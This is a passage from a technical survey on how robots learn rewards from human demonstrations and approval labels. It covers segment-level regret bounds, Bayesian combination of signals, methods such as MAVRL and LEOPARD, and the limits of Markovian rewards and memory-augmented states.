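| 1 | 100 | 50 | 72 billion |
| 5 | 20 | 10 | 148 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 12 |
| 20 | 5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.3 |

The factor comes from the flat ends of the logistic curve. Raising a segment's total from 0 to 0.5 raises the chance of approval from 50 to 62 percent, a difference that can be detected with a few dozen to a few hundred labels. Raising it from 4.5 to 5 raises the chance only from 98.9 to 99.3 percent. At a total of 50, every label is a yes, so the robot can't learn from them to tell a good action from a slightly worse one.

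Most of the benefit comes from the first few cuts. Going from one label to 20 reduces the factor from billions to 3.5, while going from 20 to 100 reduces it only to 1.3. The lower bound also contains √m, which grows as the segments get shorter, so for these values the bound stops falling at about 50 segments. In Du and colleagues' simulations, regret fell rapidly as the number of segments increased. Liu and colleagues also found a substantial fall in a milder setting, with 24 steps and rewards of at most 0.1, where the factor is only 3.3 even with a single label.

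Results for sums suggest that shorter segments help by fixing the saturation of yes-or-no labels, rather than by giving the robot more data. Liu and colleagues show that when the robot receives the noisy total of each segment, the best achievable regret is of order d√(HN), whatever the number of segments. With more segments, the robot gets more totals, but each covers fewer steps, and the two effects cancel out.

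The worst case also depends on the judge's standard staying fixed. In the tasks used to prove the lower bound, every segment earns a large positive total, so the judge approves almost everything. If the judge became stricter as the robot improved, the answers would stay closer to an even split between yes and no. This could happen if people judge behaviour against their expectations, as Jeon and colleagues assume, but the learner would then have to track a changing threshold.

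It is less clear where to make the cuts. Du and colleagues suggest that people can judge a drive more easily in pieces, such as crossing an intersection or parking, which vary in length. In Liu and colleagues' analysis, each segment adds a term to the bound that grows exponentially with the segment's length, so one long segment can dominate and equal segments give the best bound. Equal segments also did best in their simulations with four and six segments. They leave open whether a better algorithm could gain from unequal cuts, and their model does not account for any benefit from questions that are easier to answer. A different argument by Emadi also favours evenly spaced checkpoints if every stage degrades the signal equally. Otherwise, the checkpoints should be closer together where the signal degrades fastest.

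### When every step has to be right

All these regret results, except the one for the general version of Chatterji and colleagues' algorithm, add up contributions from individual steps, so a good step can make up for a bad one. In that case, whole-trajectory feedback is less of a handicap than it seems. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) challenges the common view that feedback on outcomes is inherently harder to learn from than feedback on every step. According to Emadi, the two are equivalent up to polynomial factors in standard settings, provided the data cover the behaviour of interest well enough.

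Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, study a robot that learns from a fixed set of recorded attempts, each labelled with one noisy number whose average is the true total reward. To get within ε of the best policy, the robot needs on the order of H⁴/ε² attempts, and they prove that no algorithm can do better, up to logarithmic factors. This is a factor of H more than it would need if it saw the reward at every step. Comparisons between pairs of attempts give a guarantee that depends on H in the same way.

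Learning from yes-or-no labels can take far more attempts when a single mistake spoils the whole attempt. For example, most people would not approve of a robot that laid 19 places perfectly and smashed the last plate. Ren and Xie model such tasks by multiplying the step rewards, each 0 or 1, so that an attempt earns 1 only if every step succeeds. They prove that a robot learning from recorded attempts at a task with H steps may then need on the order of 2^H of them, even if it knows exactly what each action does and the data contain plenty of examples of the right action at each step. If each of 20 steps offers two choices and only one sequence is right, a robot choosing at random succeeds about once in a million attempts.

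In such a task, a yes confirms all 20 steps and so solves the credit assignment problem, while a no shows only that at least one step was wrong, which leaves more than a million possible patterns of right and wrong steps. A robot that can choose its own attempts is better off than one with a fixed dataset. The first approval is the hardest to get, but the robot can then change one step at a time and see which changes the person rejects.

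Adding up step scores can also give the wrong training objective when success requires every step to be correct. Emadi gives the example of a process with 100 steps, each correct 99 percent of the time. On average 99 steps are correct, so the sum is high, but all 100 are correct only 37 percent of the time. Emadi suggests training on the sum at first, because it is easier to learn from, and moving to the all-correct criterion as the policy improves.

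### What a threshold hides

A yes-or-no label does not distinguish between attempts on the same side of the threshold, so it does not show progress among rejected attempts. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues, 2025) replaces the label with a multi-level score given at the end of each episode. In the test task, a robot had to collect three coins, avoid a dangerous square and reach a goal on a grid. Each coin raised the score, so the robot could learn from an attempt that collected only two. A yes-or-no label for the finished task would be the same for that attempt as for one that collected none.

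A label with four levels can carry up to two bits, and one with six levels up to 2.6. Elahi and colleagues prove that regret again grows as √N, up to logarithmic factors, if the robot knows the effects of its actions and the attempts vary enough in their features. The bound still grows exponentially with the size of the weights. In simulation, the robot learned the task with both four and six levels, but the simulations did not include yes-or-no labels, so the size of the improvement over them is unknown.

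A yes doesn't show how far an attempt is above the threshold for approval. If one order of laying the table is merely tolerable and another is ideal, a consistent teacher says yes to both every time. An inconsistent teacher's labels reveal more. Under the logistic model, a trajectory with a score of 1 gets a yes 73 percent of the time and one with a score of 3 gets it 95 percent of the time, a difference that shows up over many labels. The model therefore relies on the teacher's inconsistency to measure quality, and this works only if the teacher rejects worse attempts more often.

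It also matters whether the robot tries to maximise approvals, as in Chatterji and colleagues' work, or the underlying score, as in the work on segments. Suppose one policy always produces a score of 1, while another produces 6 half the time and −2 the other half. The second policy has the higher average score, 2 against 1, but the person approves of it only 56 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for the first. The first policy is better if the label marks what the person will tolerate, while the second is better if the label roughly measures something that adds up, such as how much work the robot gets done.

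Maximising the score is also risky because the fitted model ranks approved attempts even when the labels don't support a ranking. Suppose a person approves whenever a robot carries a mug at least 20 centimetres away from a laptop. A logistic model with distance as its feature might predict 50 percent approval at 20 centimetres and 99 percent at 30. Its score is then 4.6 at 30 centimetres and about 83 at two metres, so a robot that maximises the score would make long detours around the laptop for no benefit. A robot that maximises the chance of approval can gain at most one percentage point by moving beyond 30 centimetres.

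## Combining the two signals in one estimate

Demonstrations and approval labels are evidence about the same reward, so a learner can apply Bayes' rule to both at once. It multiplies the prior by the probability of each demonstration and then by the probability of each label:

$$P(r \mid D, L) \;\propto\; P(r)\,\prod_i P(\tau_i \mid r)\,\prod_j P(y_j \mid \tau'_j, r)$$

The τ_i are the demonstrations, the τ'_j are the trajectories the person judged, and the y_j are the verdicts. The result is the *joint posterior*, which does not depend on the order of the evidence. The demonstration term favours narrow rules, but the label term does not, because the robot chose those trajectories.

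### The table-setting example with labels

After one demonstration of plate, bowl, fork, the probabilities were 11 percent for A (any order), 22 percent for B (plate before bowl) and 67 percent for C (exactly plate, bowl, fork). The robot then tried fork, plate, bowl, which A and B allow but C forbids, and the teacher approved. Next it tried bowl, plate, fork, which only A allows, and the teacher rejected it.

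If the teacher's verdicts are never wrong, only B remains, as before. If one verdict in ten is wrong, a rule that predicts the verdict correctly gets a factor of 0.9 and any other rule gets 0.1. For the two verdicts together, B gets 0.81, while A and C each get 0.09. Multiplying by the earlier odds of 1 : 2 : 6 and rescaling gives probabilities of 4, 72 and 24 percent for A, B and C.

| Evidence so far | A, B, C if labels are never wrong | A, B, C if 10% of labels are wrong |
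|---|---|---|
| Demonstration of plate–bowl–fork | 11%, 22%, 67% | 11%, 22%, 67% |
| Also fork–plate–bowl: yes | 33%, 67%, 0% | 27%, 55%, 18% |
| Also bowl–plate–fork: no | 0%, 100%, 0% | 4%, 72%, 24% |

Two more verdicts, a yes to plate–fork–bowl and a no to fork–bowl–plate, would raise B to 96 percent.

Without the demonstration, the same two noisy verdicts would have put B at 82 percent, not 72. The demonstration made the robot less sure of B, the right rule, because it happened to show the only order that C allows. If the robot's model of the teacher is correct, extra evidence helps on average, but a particular piece can still mislead. The demonstration does give the robot an acceptable order at the start, so it does not have to search for its first approval.

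### When the evidence is not independent

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent given the reward. Jeon and colleagues make this assumption when they combine signals. It requires the person's mistakes to be unrelated to each other, though demonstrations and labels can still be related because both depend on the reward. The robot can also use everything it has learned so far to decide which trajectory to show next. That decision depends on the unknown reward only through the data already collected, so its probability is the same for every candidate reward and cancels out.

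Repeated questions can easily break the assumption that the teacher's errors are independent. Suppose the teacher misremembers what the robot did with the fork and wrongly rejects the order fork, plate, bowl. If the robot asks about the same attempt three times, it will probably get the same wrong answer each time. A robot that assumes independent errors at a rate of 10 percent will treat these answers as odds of 729 to 1 against every rule that accepts the order, when they justify odds of only 9 to 1.

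A habit that affects both the demonstrations and the approval labels is a more serious problem. A teacher who always puts the fork down last may also reject other orders at first sight because they look unfamiliar. The labels would then make the habit look like a requirement, when they were supposed to show that it isn't one. A teacher's standard can also shift. If people judge a robot against their expectations, a teacher who has just watched ten bad attempts may approve a mediocre one, so the verdict depends on the earlier attempts as well as on the reward.

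Demonstrations can depend on earlier events too. If the teacher has just seen the robot start with the bowl, they may choose the next demonstration to correct that mistake rather than pick at random from the acceptable orders. The size principle would then give that demonstration the wrong weight.

Jeon and colleagues argue that when people can give several kinds of feedback, the kind they pick also carries information. They call this *meta-choice*. For example, someone who switches a robot off has chosen not to correct it, which suggests that stopping was the more appropriate response. A learner that multiplies the usual likelihoods does not use this information.

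Adding approved attempts to the set of demonstrations is a shortcut that also creates a dependency where there was none. If the robot copies the demonstrated order and the teacher says yes, that answer should not change the estimate. But if the robot counts the attempt as a second demonstration, the probability of C rises from 67 to 88 percent. The robot could become almost certain of the wrong rule by repeating one safe order and counting each approved attempt as a new demonstration.

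### One formula for both signals

Jeon and colleagues' framework, *reward-rational choice*, handles many signals in the same way. For each signal, the learner needs the set of options that the person chose from and a *grounding function*, ψ, which maps each option to robot behaviour. The mapping is needed because a reward scores trajectories, and a button press or a "no" is not a trajectory. For an off switch, the options are pressing it and leaving it alone. Pressing it maps to the trajectory so far followed by standing still, and leaving it alone maps to the trajectory the robot was going to complete. A press is therefore evidence that standing still was better than carrying on.

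A demonstrated trajectory simply maps to itself, and a "no" maps to the trajectory the person expected. If that expected trajectory has reward r₀ and we write y = +1 for yes and −1 for no, the two signals together have the likelihood

$$P(D, L \mid r) = \prod_i \frac{\exp(\beta_D\, r(\tau_i))}{\sum_{\tau}\exp(\beta_D\, r(\tau))}\;\prod_j \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-y_j\,\beta_L\,[\,r(\tau'_j)-r_0\,]\big)}$$

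The second product is the logistic label model with a threshold at r₀. We have to estimate r₀ from the labels, which show which trajectories fall on each side of it. We can't locate it from demonstrations, because if we add 10 points to the reward of every trajectory, the extra points cancel in the demonstration term.

Each signal has its own rationality parameter, β_D for demonstrations and β_L for labels. The learner can fix β by convention when it uses one signal, but it can fix only one of the two parameters this way when it combines both. The ratio of β_D to β_L reflects how reliably the person demonstrates the task compared with how reliably they judge it, so the learner must be given this ratio or estimate it.

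### What happens when the error rates are wrong

The table shows how much this matters when the demonstration and the two verdicts stay the same. A demonstrator with β = 1 is unreliable and would choose a forbidden order 27 percent of the time under rule B.

| Assumed demonstrator | Assumed label error | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never errs | 1% | 0.5% | 97% | 3% |
| Never errs | 10% | 4% | 72% | 24% |
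| Never errs | 30% | 9% | 40% | 51% |
| β = 1 | 10% | 6% | 81% | 13% |
| β = 1 | 30% | 15% | 52% | 32% |

If the robot trusts the demonstration completely and the labels only a little, it chooses C, even though the teacher has approved an order that C forbids. If it trusts the demonstration less, it favours B again. Trusting the labels too much is also dangerous, because at an assumed error rate of 1 percent, a single mistaken label counts 99 to 1 against the correct hypothesis.

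In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) used simulations to measure the effect of such errors. Their method learns one reward from demonstrations, pairwise comparisons, ratings and emergency stops. In small grid worlds, they gave it one demonstration, 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 trajectories that a simulated supervisor could stop. When its assumptions about the feedback were right, it scored 100 on two of the grids, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is close to optimal.

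They then made one signal much noisier than the method assumed. When that signal was comparisons, ratings or stops, the score stayed at 90 or above on both grids. When the demonstrator was close to random and the method still assumed near-optimal behaviour, the score fell to 38 on one grid and 50 on the other. Misreading a single demonstration therefore lowered the score more than misreading any of the much larger sets of other feedback. One reason is that the likelihood of a demonstration contains a factor for every action, so a wrong β_D enters many times. The scores are averages over ten runs, with standard errors of up to 17 points, but the drop is much larger.

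Baur and colleagues say an advantage is that nobody has to set weights for the different signals by hand. The formula has no explicit weights, but its noise parameters determine how much each signal counts. These parameters are easier to justify than hand-set weights, because each describes something we could measure, such as how often a person gives a different verdict on the same attempt. Baur and colleagues suggest that a learner could also estimate them together with the reward.

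### From criticising a policy to criticising a trajectory

The earliest methods that combined the two signals did not estimate a reward. Cui and Niekum's *Active Reward Learning from Critiques* describes a 2007 method in which Argall and colleagues used people's critiques to directly adjust a nearest-neighbour policy, which finds the recorded state most similar to the current one and copies the action from the demonstration. A negative mark made the recorded points behind the bad behaviour less likely to be used again. The robot could therefore improve on its demonstrations, but what it learned stayed tied to the recorded states.

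In 2010, Judah and colleagues alternated critique sessions, in which people marked the agent's choices as good or bad, with sessions in which the agent practised by itself. According to Cui and Niekum, the method encoded the critiques as reward values for learning a policy. Practice requires a reward separate from the critiques, so this approach suits tasks where a usable reward exists and people's advice speeds up the learning.

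Shiarlis and colleagues brought failures into the estimate of the reward in 2016, with a method called inverse reinforcement learning from failure. The data are two sets of recordings, successes and failures, so each recording has a yes-or-no label, although a demonstrator produced all of them. Let μ_S and μ_F be the average feature totals of the successes and the failures, and μ_π those of the learned policy π. Leaving aside differences in where the recordings start, the method solves

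$$\max_{\pi,\,\theta}\; H(\pi) + \theta\cdot(\mu_\pi-\mu_F) - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mu_\pi=\mu_S$$

H(π) is the entropy of the policy, as in maximum-entropy IRL, and the constraint makes the policy match the successes. The new part is θ, an extra set of reward weights. For a given policy, the best θ is (μ_π − μ_F)/λ, so a feature gains extra weight only if the policy and the failures differ on it. The constant λ controls how much the failures count.

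The logistic example used two features, "plate before bowl" and "fork last", each +1 or −1. A success of plate, bowl, fork has totals (1, 1), and a failure of bowl, plate, fork has totals (−1, 1). Once the policy matches the success, subtracting the failure's totals from the policy's gives (2, 0). The failure therefore adds weight to "plate before bowl" and none to "fork last", which is how we separated the teacher's rule from the habit earlier. However, averages can hide failures. If half the failed attempts carry a mug too close to a laptop and the other half carry it too far away, the average distance may look good.

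Cui and Niekum put critiques into a posterior over rewards in 2018. The robot proposes a trajectory, and the person cuts it into segments and marks each one good or bad. "Good" means that every action in the segment is the best available, and "bad" means that every action is worse than the best. For an action a in state s, the model is

$$P(\text{good}\mid r)=\frac{\exp(\alpha\,Q(s,a))}{\sum_b \exp(\alpha\,Q(s,b))},\qquad P(\text{bad}\mid r)=1-P(\text{good}\mid r)$$

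Q(s, a) is the total reward from taking action a and behaving optimally afterwards, and α plays the role of β. The likelihood of all the critiques is the product of the likelihoods for the individual actions. Since the posterior is too complicated to calculate exactly, the method takes small random steps through the space of rewards. It accepts or rejects each step according to how much more or less probable the new reward is than the current one, and the rewards it visits serve as a sample from the posterior.

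The formula for "good" is the same as the usual one for a demonstrated action, so it has the same flaw as treating approved attempts as demonstrations. If two actions are equally good, each has a probability of at most one half. After the plate, rule B accepts either the bowl or the fork, while rule C accepts only the bowl. A "good" mark on the bowl therefore favours C over B by up to two to one, even though both rules accept the bowl.

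The assumption about bad segments is also strict, because it treats every action in a bad segment as bad. Suppose a segment has three actions, and under the true reward they have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 of being good. If a person marks the whole segment bad because of the third action, the true reward looks very unlikely, since it gives this mark a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or about 1 percent. If "bad" meant only that the segment contains a mistake, the probability would be 92 percent. The person therefore has to cut tightly around the mistake, but this leaves the learner with much less credit assignment to do than a verdict on the whole trajectory would.

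The robot also chooses which trajectory to show. For each candidate, it estimates how far each possible mark would shift the posterior and weights the shifts by the marks' predicted probabilities. Building the most informative trajectory one action at a time can produce pointless back-and-forth movements that people would struggle to judge. Cui and Niekum therefore pick from trajectories that are optimal under some reward in the sample, so that the robot is at least pursuing a consistent goal in each one. Shah and colleagues also choose attempts for the person to judge, but they do so using a posterior over logical rules.

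In one small example on a five-by-five grid, the robot began with two demonstrations and asked about one action at a time. Its policy loss fell from 60 percent to 32 percent after one query and to zero after four. In larger simulated tasks, Cui and Niekum report that the method compared favourably with earlier query methods and with random queries.

### Orderings in place of verdicts

More recent studies combine demonstrations with a wider range of signals, but they have not tested plain approval labels. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, turn all feedback into statements that some trajectories are better than others. Their method, LEOPARD, places successful demonstrations above everything the agent has done and failed demonstrations below it. It also uses pairwise comparisons and, where they exist, rankings among the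 demonstrations. If the feedback places a set W of trajectories below τ, the probability of that judgement is

$$P(\tau \text{ above } W)=\frac{\exp(\beta R(\tau))}{\exp(\beta R(\tau))+\sum_{\tau'\in W}\exp(\beta R(\tau'))}$$

This is the noisy-choice formula with a short list of options, W. The usual demonstration model sums over every possible trajectory, but W contains only recorded ones, so a neural network can learn from it directly. After each round of training, the agent produces new trajectories, which are added to W.

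The short list causes a problem once the agent performs well. If the teacher demonstrates the order plate, bowl, fork and the robot produces the equally acceptable fork, plate, bowl, the method still ranks the robot's attempt below the demonstration. The reward model can fit that ranking only by favouring the teacher's habitual order.

Brown and colleagues also describe how their framework could encode approval labels by ranking every approved trajectory above every rejected one. With ten approvals and ten rejections, this orders 100 of the 190 possible pairs. With ten approvals and no rejections, it orders no pairs, so the method would learn nothing from the labels, whereas the logistic model would still learn that all ten trajectories are probably above the threshold.

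LEOPARD was tested with simulated feedback on four standard control tasks. With half the feedback budget spent on comparisons and half on demonstrations, it scored 5,650 on Half Cheetah, where a simulated two-legged body has to run. The usual approach, training on demonstrations and then on comparisons, scored 1,540 at best. Brown and colleagues note that training in stages can lose information present only in the demonstrations. An exact posterior would avoid this problem because it does not depend on the order of the evidence.

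The results for different mixtures are less tidy. Higher scores are better, and scores are not comparable between tasks.

| Feedback | Half Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful demonstrations only | 5,020 | 580 | −34 | 3,000 |
| With comparisons | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |
| With failed demonstrations | 2,870 | 883 | −169 | 754 |
| With both | 3,640 | 514 | −120 | 1,580 |

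Failed demonstrations raised the score on Cliff Walking, where the main thing to learn is not to step off the edge, and lowered it on the other three tasks. The drop on Ant, a four-legged walking task, is too large to be noise, but the drop on Lunar Lander could be noise. Scores may have fallen partly because each mixture had a fixed number of demonstrations, so more failures meant fewer successes. The failures also came from agents trained to get the lowest possible reward, so they probably showed behaviour far worse than anything a person would need to rule out. Rejected attempts that nearly succeeded would be more informative about the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. The Cliff Walking figures exclude up to 3 of the 16 runs in each row because their scores were extremely low.

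### Averaging separate rewards

Another option is to learn a separate reward from each signal and average the rewards. Metz and colleagues did this with six kinds of simulated feedback, including demonstrations and ratings from 1 to 10. On Half Cheetah, the average did as well as the best single signal. On a two-legged walking task, it did no better than a typical single signal, and sometimes worse. In earlier trials on Half Cheetah, every pair of signals without corrections did better than either signal alone. Corrections were the weakest signal in those trials, and mixtures that included them did worse.

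Averaging includes each model's score even where the model has no relevant data. A reward model learned only from demonstrations still scores a failed attempt, and that score counts as much as one from a model trained on many failures. Metz and colleagues also tried giving less weight to models with high estimated uncertainty, but this did not solve the problem, possibly because those estimates were poor.

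In the table-setting example, the demonstration alone gives 11, 22 and 67 percent for A, B and C, and the two noisy verdicts alone give 9, 82 and 9 percent. Averaging these gives 10, 52 and 38 percent, while the joint posterior gives 4, 72 and 24 percent. Both sources count against A, and the joint posterior adds up that evidence, making A less likely than either source alone does, whereas averaging leaves it about as likely.

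Baur and colleagues compared averaging separately learned rewards with learning one reward from all four signals. On a grid with a cliff, averaging scored 54.9 and joint learning scored 100. On Lunar Lander, the scores were 59.9 and 93.5.

Their method represents the posterior with a neural network, which gives each state and action a mean reward and a variance. During training, it draws rewards from these distributions and computes how probable each piece of feedback would be given those rewards. A second network estimates the Q-values, which the models of demonstrations and stops use. The two networks train together, with a penalty if the rewards and Q-values are inconsistent. This avoids solving the task again for every candidate reward, and on the grids the method took about a thirtieth as long as sampling.

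The ratings in this study had five levels, but the same model covers approval labels. It assumes that a person compares the trajectory's return, plus some noise, with a series of cut-offs. With two levels there is only one cut-off, ψ, and the probability of the higher rating is 1/(1 + exp(ψ − R(τ))). This is the logistic label model with a threshold learned from the data. The results for demonstrations and ratings are therefore the closest evidence here on combining demonstrations with approval, although five levels carry more information than two.

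In one comparison, Baur and colleagues gave every mixture the same total amount of feedback, 64 pieces on the grids and 256 on Lunar Lander, and used an automatic search to choose how to divide it.

| Task | Demonstrations | Ratings | Both | All four signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 45.4 | 61.6 | 99.1 | 61.9 |
| Grid with a sparse reward | 60.7 | 64.7 | 88.2 | 52.9 |
| Grid with a trap | 45.0 | 59.2 | 55.5 | 46.3 |
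| Lunar Lander | 115.7 | 56.6 | 101.4 | 112.4 |

On the first two grids, demonstrations and ratings together did far better than either alone, and better than all four signals combined. On the grid with a trap, the pair did no better than ratings alone. On Lunar Lander, demonstrations alone scored above 100, the score from training on the true reward, so there was nothing left for ratings to improve. The comparison counts a demonstration and a rating equally, although a person would usually need longer to give a demonstration. All the feedback was simulated, with the kind of errors that the model assumes.

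A stop is close to a rejection, but it also shows when the person lost patience. In the model, a stop becomes more likely as mistakes build up, and recent mistakes count more than old ones. On the sparse grid, adding stops to demonstrations raised the score from 95 to 100. The amount of each signal was fixed, so using both also meant more feedback in total.

### Which signal to ask for next

If the robot can ask for either signal, it can estimate how much each would reduce its uncertainty. After the first demonstration in the table-setting example, a second one would provide 0.62 bits of information about the rule on average, assuming the teacher picks at random among the acceptable orders. A reliable verdict on the order fork, plate, bowl would provide 0.92 bits, because the robot gives a yes a probability of one third. One on the order bowl, plate, fork would provide only 0.50 bits, because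 a no is already likely.

The label is the better choice here because there are only three rules and the robot can choose an order that separates them well. With thousands of candidates, demonstrations would usually be better, because a label gives at most one bit. Jeon and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations with demonstrations and comparisons. Demonstrations were best early on, when the robot knew little about the reward, and comparisons became better later for fine-tuning. They suggest subtracting a penalty for the person's time, which would make labels the better choice sooner.

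A good choice of questions can also make a second signal unnecessary. Larian and colleagues studied a teacher who never errs and picks both the environments and the feedback. Each piece of feedback from this teacher rules out some rewards with certainty, so combining signals means keeping only the rewards that satisfy all of them. An extra signal can't make this set larger. The harm that Brown and colleagues and Metz and colleagues observed must therefore come from things this setting excludes, such as noise, wrong assumptions about people, imperfect training or less feedback of the more useful kind.

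Larian and colleagues' algorithm first picks the set of environments that can rule out the most rewards, then picks feedback within those environments. They tested the learned rewards on layouts the teacher had not used. In a simple grid world, the algorithm reached zero regret using only demonstrations, only comparisons, only corrections or only stops, so a second signal could not have improved the result. With the same number of randomly chosen questions, some regret remained for every signal.

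Choosing questions at random also changed which signal was best. In a grid with lava, stops worked better than comparisons, although a stop usually gives less information. The simulated teacher tended to stop the robot just before it entered the lava, while two randomly chosen trajectories rarely differed in whether they touched it. Yes-or-no approval of whole trajectories would have the same problem as comparisons, because a person can't reject the robot for going near the lava if it never does.

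## Tasks that a step-by-step reward cannot express

Once the robot has learned that the plate has to go down before the bowl, it needs a reward that enforces this rule. A reward for the finished table can't do this, because all six orders of placing the items produce the same table and so get the same reward.

A reward for each step does better here. We can subtract a point whenever the robot puts the bowl on a table with no plate. This reward is Markovian because the current state shows whether the plate is there. But it only works while the plate stays in view. If a cook takes the plate away to fill it, the table looks as if it never had a plate, and the robot loses a point for placing the bowl correctly.

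### A rule that no step reward fits

Step rewards cannot express some rules even if nothing leaves the table. Suppose the robot lays two places, each with a fork and a knife. The teacher accepts either order, as long as it is the same at both places. When the robot starts on the second place, the first has a fork and a knife either way, so the points for the second place can't depend on the order used at the first. Suppose the first place earns *a* points if the fork goes down first and *b* if the knife does, and the second earns *c* for fork first and *d* for knife first.

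| First place | Second place | Teacher's verdict | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fork first | Fork first | Yes | a + c |
| Knife first | Knife first | Yes | b + d |
| Fork first | Knife first | No | a + d |
| Knife first | Fork first | No | b + c |

The two approved returns add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the two rejected ones. The approved attempts therefore can't both score higher than the rejected ones, whatever values we choose.

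Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, prove that there are tasks no Markovian reward can express, whether we define a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. One of their examples has the same structure as the two places. A robot has two actions and must take a different one in each of two states. Any Markovian reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal also makes the unacceptable ones optimal. They also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable Markovian reward, and this became more common as the acceptable policies differed more.

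The difficulty disappears if we only require one particular policy to be optimal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, show that a Markovian reward can always achieve this if the policy picks a fixed action in each state. For example, we could reward the robot for putting the fork first at both places. The robot would then lay the table acceptably, but knife first at both places would score lower, even though that is also acceptable. Skalse and Abate prefer the stricter test that the reward rank all policies correctly, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best one.

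### Adding memory to the state

The repair is to add a summary of the past to the state. For the two places, one bit is enough, recording which piece went down first at the first place. The points for the second place can then depend on that bit, and the reward is Markovian again. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, write the general form as

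$$R(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1}), \qquad h_{t+1} = \delta(h_t, s_t, a_t)$$

where h is the summary, called the *hidden state*, and δ is the rule that updates it after each step. In a treasure hunt described by Rens, Raskin and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models*, collecting the treasure earns 95 points if the agent has found a map and then hired a guide, and nothing if it went from the map to the jeweller instead. If h records how far the agent has got, each of these is an ordinary reward for one step, and standard planning and learning methods work.

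Both the policy and the reward need the memory. If the robot has no record of which piece it put down first at the first place, it can't match that order at the second, however accurate its reward is. When Early and colleagues trained agents on the true reward without giving them the hidden state, the agents did poorly.

Adding memory increases the number of states, and the robot has to learn what to do in each. In the two-place task, the bit raises the number from 7 to 11. In general, a memory with k possible values can multiply the number of states by k. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* gives the example of a robot that has to dry itself after stepping in water and before recharging. This takes two bits, one for whether the robot is wet and one for whether it has recharged while wet, so there can be four times as many states.

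Each independent rule that needs one bit of memory can double the number of states, so ten such rules can multiply it by 1,024. While several candidate rules remain possible, a learner has to keep track of all of them. Shah and colleagues do this by adding the progress made on each candidate rule to the state.

Storing the whole history would cover every rule, but it would mean tracking far more possibilities. A table with ten different objects has 1,024 visible states, one for each set of objects already in place, and there are almost 10 million ways to reach them if no object is placed more than once. The number of histories generally grows exponentially with the length of the attempt, which *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* calls the "curse of history". A practical method therefore has to keep only the part of the past that matters to the person.

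### Six kinds of dependency

How much memory a rule needs depends on what the rule is about. The table gives one example of each kind of rule and the smallest memory that can track it, assuming the visible state shows nothing about the past and the reward can arrive at any step.

| Kind of dependency | Example | Smallest memory |
|---|---|---|
| Order | The plate goes down before the bowl | 1 bit: whether the plate has gone down |
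| Condition that must hold throughout | The arm never touches the laptop | 1 bit: whether it has touched it |
| Clock time and deadlines | The soup arrives within 60 seconds of the start | A clock from 0 to 60 seconds, plus "too late": 62 values, or 6 bits |
| Counts and repetitions | The robot knocks exactly twice | A count of 0, 1, 2 or more: 2 bits |
| Accumulated amounts | The robot pours 200 ml in several goes | A running total, here in steps of 10 ml, plus "too much": 22 values, or 5 bits |
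| Early events that leave no visible trace | The robot washes its gripper before it touches food | 1 bit: whether it has washed |

The kinds overlap, since washing before touching food is also a matter of order. But a plate usually stays in view, while a clean gripper may look just like a dirty one. Early and colleagues isolate this problem in a task where an agent has to visit one zone to collect a key before a treasure in another zone is worth anything, but the state contains only the agent's position. When they trained models to predict the return, a model without memory had a mean squared error of 7.8, compared with 0.36 for the best model with memory.

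A condition that must hold throughout, such as never touching the laptop, causes the least trouble for a step-by-step reward, because we can penalise each touch as it happens. If the penalty is large enough, the robot will learn to keep away. But the penalties add up, so an attempt with two touches is penalised twice as much as an attempt with one, while a person who rejects any contact would judge both the same. With the bit that records whether the robot has touched the laptop, the penalty applies only once.

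Clocks, counts and amounts need more values as they get more precise or cover a larger range. If we measure the soup deadline in tenths of a second instead of seconds, the clock needs about ten times as many values. *About Time* (2025) handles delays and deadlines by adding clocks to reward machines, small automata that output rewards. If a count has no upper limit, as in "bring back as many cups as you took out", no fixed number of bits can store it. *Counting Reward Automata* (2023) adds counters for such tasks.

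Other tasks need an ordered record of past actions. In *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning*, Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that has to find treasure in a maze and return by exactly the same path. The agent records its moves on a stack, adding each one on the way in and removing the most recent one as it reverses it on the way out. With four directions, there are more than a million possible paths of ten moves. But to choose its next move on the way back, the agent only needs the top of the stack, which has five possible values (four directions or empty). The policy can therefore use much less memory than the reward requires.

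Memory does not help a reward express requirements about what the robot could have done. Skalse and Abate's example is "you should always be able to return to the start state". A robot can take identical recorded steps in two buildings but satisfy this requirement in only one, because in the other a door would have locked behind it. A reward can express the requirement for a particular building if someone works out which states allow a return, but Skalse and Abate prove that no single ordinary reward does so for all environments.

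### When the score so far changes the best action

Chatterji and colleagues note that, under the logistic label model, a robot can need memory even if the person's standard is a sum of step scores. This is because the logistic curve is steep in the middle and flat at both ends.

Suppose a robot has only the dessert left to serve. Serving it plain is certain to add 1 to the total. Setting it alight is equally likely to go well, which adds 4, or badly, which subtracts 4. Nothing in the kitchen shows how well the earlier courses went.

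| Total before dessert | Chance of approval, plain | Chance of approval, alight | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 12% | 37% | Alight |
| +1 | 88% | 52% | Plain |

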